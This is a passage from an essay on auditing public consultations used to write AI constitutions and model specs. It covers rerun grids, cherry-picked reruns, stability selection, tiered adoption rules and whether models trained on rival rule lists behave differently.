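Translated statements need their own check. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) warns that nuances of translation can complicate how people interpret a question. A difference between two countries' answers may therefore come from the translation rather than their values.

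These tests can be small because they are meant to discover ideas, not to measure support. If 5% of people would mention an idea in reply to an open question, asking 60 people gives about a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. For an idea that 2% would mention, the auditor needs to ask about 150 people for the same chance. Any new idea can then go on a menu for a proper vote.

### Choosing the reruns that look good

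In the grid of eight reruns for the invented consultation, S4, "Refuse illegal requests", has an inclusion share of 50%. A convener who wanted S4 to look safe could publish only the four reruns that adopt it and report that it survived every test. Alternatively, the convener could publish all eight and add 92 copies of the original analysis that differ only in their random starting point. If every copy adopts S4, as the original did, its share rises to 96%.

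The padded audit is harder to catch because the auditor hides nothing. Many reruns with identical results may mean only that the changes were trivial, so a reader should check how many different choices the auditor changed, and by how much, rather than count the reruns.

Dong and colleagues set a better example in their study of ambiguity. They had to choose how many people in each opinion group must have voted on a statement for it to count. They reported the correlation between ambiguity and support at every cut-off from 0 to 90%, which gave about 120 confidence intervals. One isolated interval favoured the idea that ambiguity builds support, and they attributed it to chance. Someone defending that idea could have reported only that cut-off.

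Publishing the full plan in advance makes such selection visible if outsiders can check what the convener did. Polis makes this difficult because its exports contain the final status of each statement but not the time of each moderation decision, and a convener can switch strict moderation on or off during the conversation. Gelauff advises conveners to decide and document beforehand which statements they will admit, and platforms to keep an independent record of the settings. An outside auditor needs both records, the rejected statements, and the right to publish without the convener's approval. The convener shouldn't be able to replace an auditor for finding problems.

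The auditor can also invite a critic to run an adversarial rerun, trying to remove as many rules as possible with as few changes as possible. The critic must choose changes from the published list of defensible options, because a sufficiently unreasonable change could remove almost any rule. For each rule, the auditor reports the smallest number of changes that removes it. In the invented consultation, one change is enough to remove S4, either using the other clustering method or leaving "Never lie" as a separate statement. No combination in the grid removes S1, S2 or S3. Adding trivial reruns to the audit wouldn't improve S4's result on this test.

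### When an unstable result is sound

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and reject a result that changes for a good reason. In the earlier example, 14 of 20 consensus statements written by a language model supported reporting illegal activity. If the participants are evenly divided, a model whose statements always supported the same side would pass the rerun test but misrepresent the public more consistently than the model in the example.

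The auditor has to find out whether an even split reflects real disagreement, since people who guess will also divide about equally. One way is to ask the same people again a few weeks later. If a fifth of them change their answers, as many as two fifths may have been guessing, because a guesser gives the same answer twice about half the time. If almost nobody changes, the disagreement is probably real.

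In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of test for the human ratings used to train chatbots. They also recommend checking whether answers stay the same when the question is put in equivalent words. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts, so inconsistent raters don't simply cancel one another out. They also warn that a person can be perfectly consistent while understanding a word differently from everyone else. An even split that passes the repeat test could still come from a vague statement, so the auditor should also ask both sides about concrete cases.

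When two rules are nearly tied, the auditor should check how far the scores move as well as whether the list changes. Under the second clustering method, S4 falls by 0.009 and S5 rises by 0.025. Both changes are smaller than the scores' standard errors, so the swap reflects almost equal support for the two rules. If changing the moderator had lowered S4 to 0.60, a near tie could not explain the drop, and the auditor should look for a fault in the moderation.

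Two rules can have equal support without being interchangeable. Swapping one for the other is harmless if they are paraphrases, but a chatbot trained to protect privacy may behave quite differently from one trained to refuse illegal requests. When the rules differ like this, the convener should consider adopting both or asking people to choose between them.

It is harder to tell whether two whole lists are equally good. Clifford and colleagues found that lists with quite different content can predict people's choices about equally well. But if two lists each predict 65% of people's choices between pairs of responses, they could still give different predictions for up to 70% of the pairs, because they may be wrong about different pairs. The auditor should compare the two lists' predictions pair by pair, especially on requests where the changed rules would matter.

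## Setting a standard before public input is used in training

No AI developer, regulator or standards body appears to require a sensitivity audit before public input goes into training. A convener who completes one has a table of inclusion shares but no agreed rule for acting on them. Other fields have rules for how stable a result must be before anyone relies on it, and some of those rules would work for a consultation. Any standard would also have to fit the way developers now write their principles, in which the company makes the final decision.

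### Who decides today

Anthropic no longer describes Claude's values in a short list like the one the public produced in 2023. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly explain reasons and priorities, because they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, contrasts this with the earlier principles, which Anthropic used to score responses automatically. A one-line rule from a public vote would be harder to fit into the new text.

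Five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors wrote *Claude's Constitution*, and outside reviewers commented on it. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page for the document still described it as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. A principle from the public would therefore count only if Anthropic wrote it in, and the company does not appear to have put any part of the text to a public vote. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries did answer a question from the company about what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. Their answers are useful, but they were describing hopes, not voting on competing rules.

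At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final text. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI lists public feedback as a regular source of changes, along with problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Users and developers can change the defaults but not the hard rules.

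In the August 2025 study, OpenAI wrote that the higher a rule stood in the hierarchy, the less likely it was to adopt a change to that rule from the public. Reviewers also considered safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the participants' rankings couldn't reveal, such as mass manipulation. These considerations are sensible, but they probably left the public with the most influence over rules that users could already switch off.

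The October 2026 update did not change this arrangement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. People have a say as individual users, but the public has no collective vote.

Governments have taken an interest in the values of AI models but have not asked how stable public input is. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes American executive orders and purchasing rules on model values. An order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it allows vendors to meet part of this requirement by disclosing their specifications or evaluations. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose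 models to document their key design choices and assumptions. A voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency, asks organisations to collect feedback from outside the development team. A company could comply with all of these without checking whether different options would have produced different feedback.

### Standards in other fields

Drug regulators in many countries follow the guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation. Its 2019 addendum on sensitivity analysis, E9(R1), requires a company to define precisely what a clinical trial is meant to estimate. The definition covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary measure, and how to handle events such as a patient stopping the drug. A sensitivity analysis then keeps this definition fixed and changes only the assumptions used to calculate the answer. An analysis that estimates something else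 is called supplementary. In a consultation, the ranking by overall support, which already has its own grid, would be a supplementary analysis.

The addendum also recommends changing assumptions in a structured way, since changing several at once can make it hard to tell which one mattered. It leaves combined changes to be considered case by case, whereas a full grid of reruns includes every combination.

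Another technique in the addendum is tipping-point analysis, which finds how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. Suppose a seventh of each opinion group voted on a statement and 90% of those voters agreed. Its GAC would be 0.81, leaving out Polis's small adjustment for vote counts. The GAC would fall below the 2023 cut-off of 0.723 if support in each whole group were under 85%, which would happen if fewer than about 84% of the people who never saw the statement would have agreed with it. The auditor can then judge whether a gap of 6 points between voters and non-voters is plausible. The addendum sets no pass mark, so regulators have to judge each case.

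*What do I make of your latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2013) introduced sensitivity auditing for mathematical models used in policy. Under its seven rules, an auditor should, among other things, look for unstated assumptions, check whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and ask whether the model addresses the right question. The European Commission's guidance on assessing new laws recommends this approach when the people affected disagree about what the problem is.

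An auditor using the checklist could catch faults in a consultation that no rerun would reveal, such as an opening question that assumes the company should build the chatbot. But the verdict depends heavily on the auditor's judgement, so two auditors could disagree about the same process.

Elections have the firmest standard, the risk-limiting audit. Officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong winner in place. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017.

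The number of ballots depends on how close the election was. In a common version for two candidates, with a risk limit $\alpha$ and a winning margin $m$, officials expect to examine about

$$n\approx\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}$$

ballots. With a risk limit of 10%, this is about 460 ballots for a lead of 10 percentage points and 11,500 for a lead of 2 points. A consultation could copy this by spending most of its audit on statements near the cut-off. It can't copy the full hand count, because no stack of ballots contains the public's true list of rules. A risk-limiting audit could confirm that the software counted the votes correctly, but not that the convener offered the right options.

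### Stability selection

Statisticians often have to choose a few relevant variables from hundreds, such as the genes linked to a disease. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running the selection on many random halves of the data and keeping the variables chosen in at least a fraction $t$ of them. An auditor could do the same with random halves of the participants. If there are $p$ statements and each half selects $q$ of them on average, the number of false selections $V$ satisfies

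$$E[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p}$$

for $t$ above one half.

To see why, consider the participants split into two halves. If the process picks a false statement no more often than a random one, each half selects it with probability at most $q/p$, and both do with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. A statement selected in 90% of all halves is missing from 10% of them, so at most 20% of the splits have a half without it, and both halves select it in at least 80% of the splits. In general, if a fraction $t$ of all halves select a statement, both halves select it in at least a fraction $2t-1$ of the splits. For a false statement, this fraction averages at most $(q/p)^2$, so it reaches $2t-1$ with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2t-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ false statements gives the limit.

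With the 275 statements of 2023 and $t$ at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Statements selected | Largest expected number of false selections |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 33 | 5.0 |
| 95 | 41.0 |

This guarantee is useful for a list of 20, but for a list of 95 it allows more than two false selections in every five. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, since the limit is still about 33 even with $t$ close to 1. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the true number of false selections could be far lower, but the auditor couldn't use the formula to vouch for a long constitution. On the invented menu, where the convener picks four statements from six, the limit is 3.3 out of 4, which is too high to be useful.

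The formula also assumes that the process does at least as well as guessing and that the false statements are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be selected by mistake. These assumptions suit genes better than opinions. In a consultation, a false selection would presumably be a statement whose true score is below the cut-off. A statement with a true score of 0.72 would clear a cut-off of 0.723 about half the time, while one with a true score of 0.04 almost never would.

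Shah and Samworth (2013) removed both assumptions in *Variable Selection with Error Control*, but their version instead limits the number of selected statements that a random half would choose with probability at most $q/p$. For a list of 95 statements, these are the ones chosen up to 35% of the time.

All versions test only the effect of who took part, so a list drawn from a faulty set of options can still pass. But a convener could use stability selection to certify a short core of perhaps 20 principles, then test that core against changes in the options.

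### A rule with three tiers

For the rest of the list, the auditor can sort statements by inclusion share, which is the number of reruns that adopt a statement divided by the number that offer it. One workable rule is to adopt statements with a share of at least 90%, ask people again about those between 10% and 90%, and leave the others open. No theory supports these exact thresholds, so the convener should publish them before the first rerun. An adopted statement should also survive every change on the agreed list of reruns, because anyone can raise a statement's share by adding trivial reruns.

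The table applies this rule to four runs of the invented consultation: the original, one without S2, one with a clone of S1, and one that splits group A to make three opinion groups.

| Statement | Original | S2 deleted | S1 cloned | Three groups | Share | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Tell the truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 | Adopt |
| S2 Explain simply | yes | not offered | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | Adopt |
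| S3 Stay neutral on politics | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 | Adopt |
| S4 Refuse illegal requests | yes | yes | no | no | 2 of 4 | Ask again |
| S5 Protect privacy | no | yes | no | yes | 2 of 4 | Ask again |
| S6 Respect free speech | no | no | no | no | 0 of 4 | Leave open |

Before acting on the shares, the convener should repair any defect the audit found. S4 loses its place in the third run only because the list has two rules about honesty. If the convener merges them, S4 makes the list in three runs out of four, while S5 stays at two. S4 still doesn't qualify for adoption, because it drops out when there are three opinion groups. S3 qualifies by these numbers, but supporters in the two groups may understand it as different rules, so the convener should settle its meaning before adopting it.

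S4 beat S5 by 0.009, but the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.063. Repeating the same vote would take about 38,000 participants instead of 200 to show that so small a lead is not due to chance. It is more useful to ask people to choose directly between the two rules, or to ask about a case in which they conflict, such as whether the chatbot should report a user's plan to commit fraud if this means revealing private messages. If 60% of 200 people choose one answer, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the majority is clear.

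The convener should report the answers separately for each opinion group. If two groups disagree, a third option may suit both, such as reporting only threats to life.

A statement left open may still have public support. S6 never makes the list, although 78% of all participants agree with it. The chatbot's developer may still adopt a rule about free speech, but should present it as the company's own decision. The same applies to S4 if a second vote doesn't settle it. A company will probably want its chatbot to refuse illegal requests whatever the public says, and it can adopt that rule as its own.

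### Testing whether the rival lists matter

An unstable list is a smaller problem if chatbots trained on its different versions all behave the same way. Training a model on each version and comparing the models' behaviour tests this directly. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's, which they called the standard constitution. They trained both models with the same data, settings, number of steps and random seed, so only the constitution differed.

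| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness" (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from people choosing between two models' responses, and a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of those comparisons. The capability scores are practically equal, but the paper is inconsistent about harm. Its table labels the last row "harmfulness", while the text calls the same numbers harmlessness, which would reverse their meaning. The text describes the gap as only just statistically significant and says people found the standard model slightly more "helpful", presumably meaning harmless. The abstract describes the two models as equivalent on these tests.

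The 22-point gap may not be statistically significant. With 500 comparisons for each pair of models, a rough calculation gives a standard error of about 13 points for the difference, so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of 1.96. Calling the models similar is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the table which one people considered safer.

The models differed more clearly on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large drop for disability. This fits the public's principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list didn't have.

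On another test, which compares a model's answers with American opinion surveys, the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. People may want a chatbot to stay out of arguments they have themselves, so a model trained on the public's rules can give answers that are less like the public's.

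The two models also gave different answers to some individual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

The study's main weakness for an audit is that it trained only one model on each constitution. Using the same random seed doesn't remove chance, since any change in the text can alter the course of training. Without a second model trained on the same constitution, nobody knows how much of the difference in bias is due to chance. Measuring bias on nine dimensions doesn't solve this, because all the measurements come from the same two models.

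Other work suggests that the effect of changing a principle depends on what the model is asked. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants, although detailed constitutions still controlled particular harms better. Swapping S4 for S5 might therefore change little in most conversations but a lot in those about crime or personal data.

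The C3AI study of 2025 found that trained models were better at following principles worded as things to avoid than principles worded as things to do. Over half of the public's principles in 2023 were worded as things to do, so a model might follow them less closely than their popularity would suggest.

The newest work treats written rules and behaviour as separate things to test. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it released test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Shiller and Lee's *Drafting, debating, and testing rules for AI behaviour* describes a workshop they designed in which groups amend Claude's constitution and then test whether their amendments change anything. The workshop is close to what an audit needs, but it is still a plan and has no results yet.

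For the invented consultation, the convener would train two models on the original list, with different random seeds, and a third on the list with S5 instead of S4. Each model would answer several hundred ordinary requests and 100 about crime or private information. Judges who don't know which model wrote each response would record whether the model refused, helped or revealed something personal. The targeted requests are necessary because a random sample of 500 conversations has a 78% chance of missing a problem that occurs once in 2,000.

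Suppose the two models trained on the same list act differently on 6 of the 100 targeted requests, and models trained on the rival lists act differently on 30. The choice between S4 and S5 then affects behavior enough to justify paying for a second vote. If models trained on the rival lists act differently on only 8, the convener could reasonably adopt either rule and publish the near tie. Some training runs will vary more than others, so a developer that can afford it should train several models on each list.

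Training even small models takes money and access that most auditors don't have. A cheaper test is to give one existing model each list as an instruction and compare the responses. This can identify requests that deserve attention, but a model instructed to follow a list may respond differently from one trained on it.

### How strict the standard should be

A strict standard would admit only rules that survive every defensible rerun. The case for it is that a company gains authority when it says the public chose a rule, but the public never gave it that authority if the rule depends on who wrote the seed statements. A strict standard would also make it harder for a convener to steer the result.

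Bland rules survive a strict standard most easily. In the invented consultation, such a standard keeps the rules about honesty, simple explanations and political neutrality but drops those about crime and privacy, so the developer would decide the most contested questions alone. The developer might also conclude that public consultation is too much trouble, which would leave people with less influence than an imperfect process gives them.

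A standard that rises with the stakes avoids some of this. OpenAI's distinction between defaults and hard rules could provide the levels.

| Kind of rule | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| A matter of style that users can change | Adopted in most reruns, with the shares published |
| A default on honesty, privacy or politics | Adopted in at least 90% of reruns and after every single change |
| A limit that no user can remove | The same, plus a new vote with other options and other people |

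Wrongly adopting a rule can do harm, but so can leaving out a rule that would have prevented harm. The developer could therefore keep a protective rule in place while the convener asks people again, and say clearly that this is temporary.

Somebody also has to decide which rules have high stakes. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that evaluators hired by AI companies to apply the companies' own thresholds can't reassure rivals. They are writing about the speed of AI development and favour a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. A company that sets the standard for its own consultation has a similar conflict of interest, because it could put rules it dislikes in the strictest category and rules it likes in the most lenient. An outside panel, perhaps drawn by lot from earlier participants, could assign the categories before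 the vote.

A more modest proposal is to require only disclosure. The convener would publish every rerun and the developer would decide what to do with it. One practical advantage is that this fits existing law. McMullan and Frazier point out that regulating the contents of documents like the Model Spec raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. A legal duty to publish an audit might also be challenged on those grounds, but it would interfere less with what the company may write. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, and wants Anthropic to say publicly when it overrides the people it consulted.

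Unlike a risk-limiting audit, disclosure alone requires no action when the result is bad. A company could publish an inclusion share of 50% in an appendix and still announce that the public had chosen the rule. At a minimum, the standard should govern what the company may claim. A rule that falls short could still be used in training, but the company would have to present it as its own.

The strongest objection to any standard is that developers' own rules don't have to meet it. Askell and colleagues expect parts of their current thinking to look misguided later, and perhaps deeply wrong. A different team at Anthropic would surely have written a different constitution, and nobody appears to have measured how different. If a public rule must survive 288 reruns while a company rule needs only colleagues' approval, the audit gives developers a reason to ignore the public.

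Part of the answer is that the two texts make different claims. Anthropic doesn't present its constitution as the choice of the American people, and its named authors can answer for it. An audit tests whether the public made a choice, so it is most relevant where a company says the public did. But this doesn't settle what to train on when the public's rule is unstable and the only alternative is a company rule that nobody has tested.

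Developers could answer the objection by testing their own texts too. A second team could draft one section of the constitution from the same brief without seeing the original, and the company could compare how models trained on each version respond to the same requests. If the models' behaviour differed as much between the two drafts as it did between two menus of options put to the public, instability would be no reason to prefer the company's rule to the public's.
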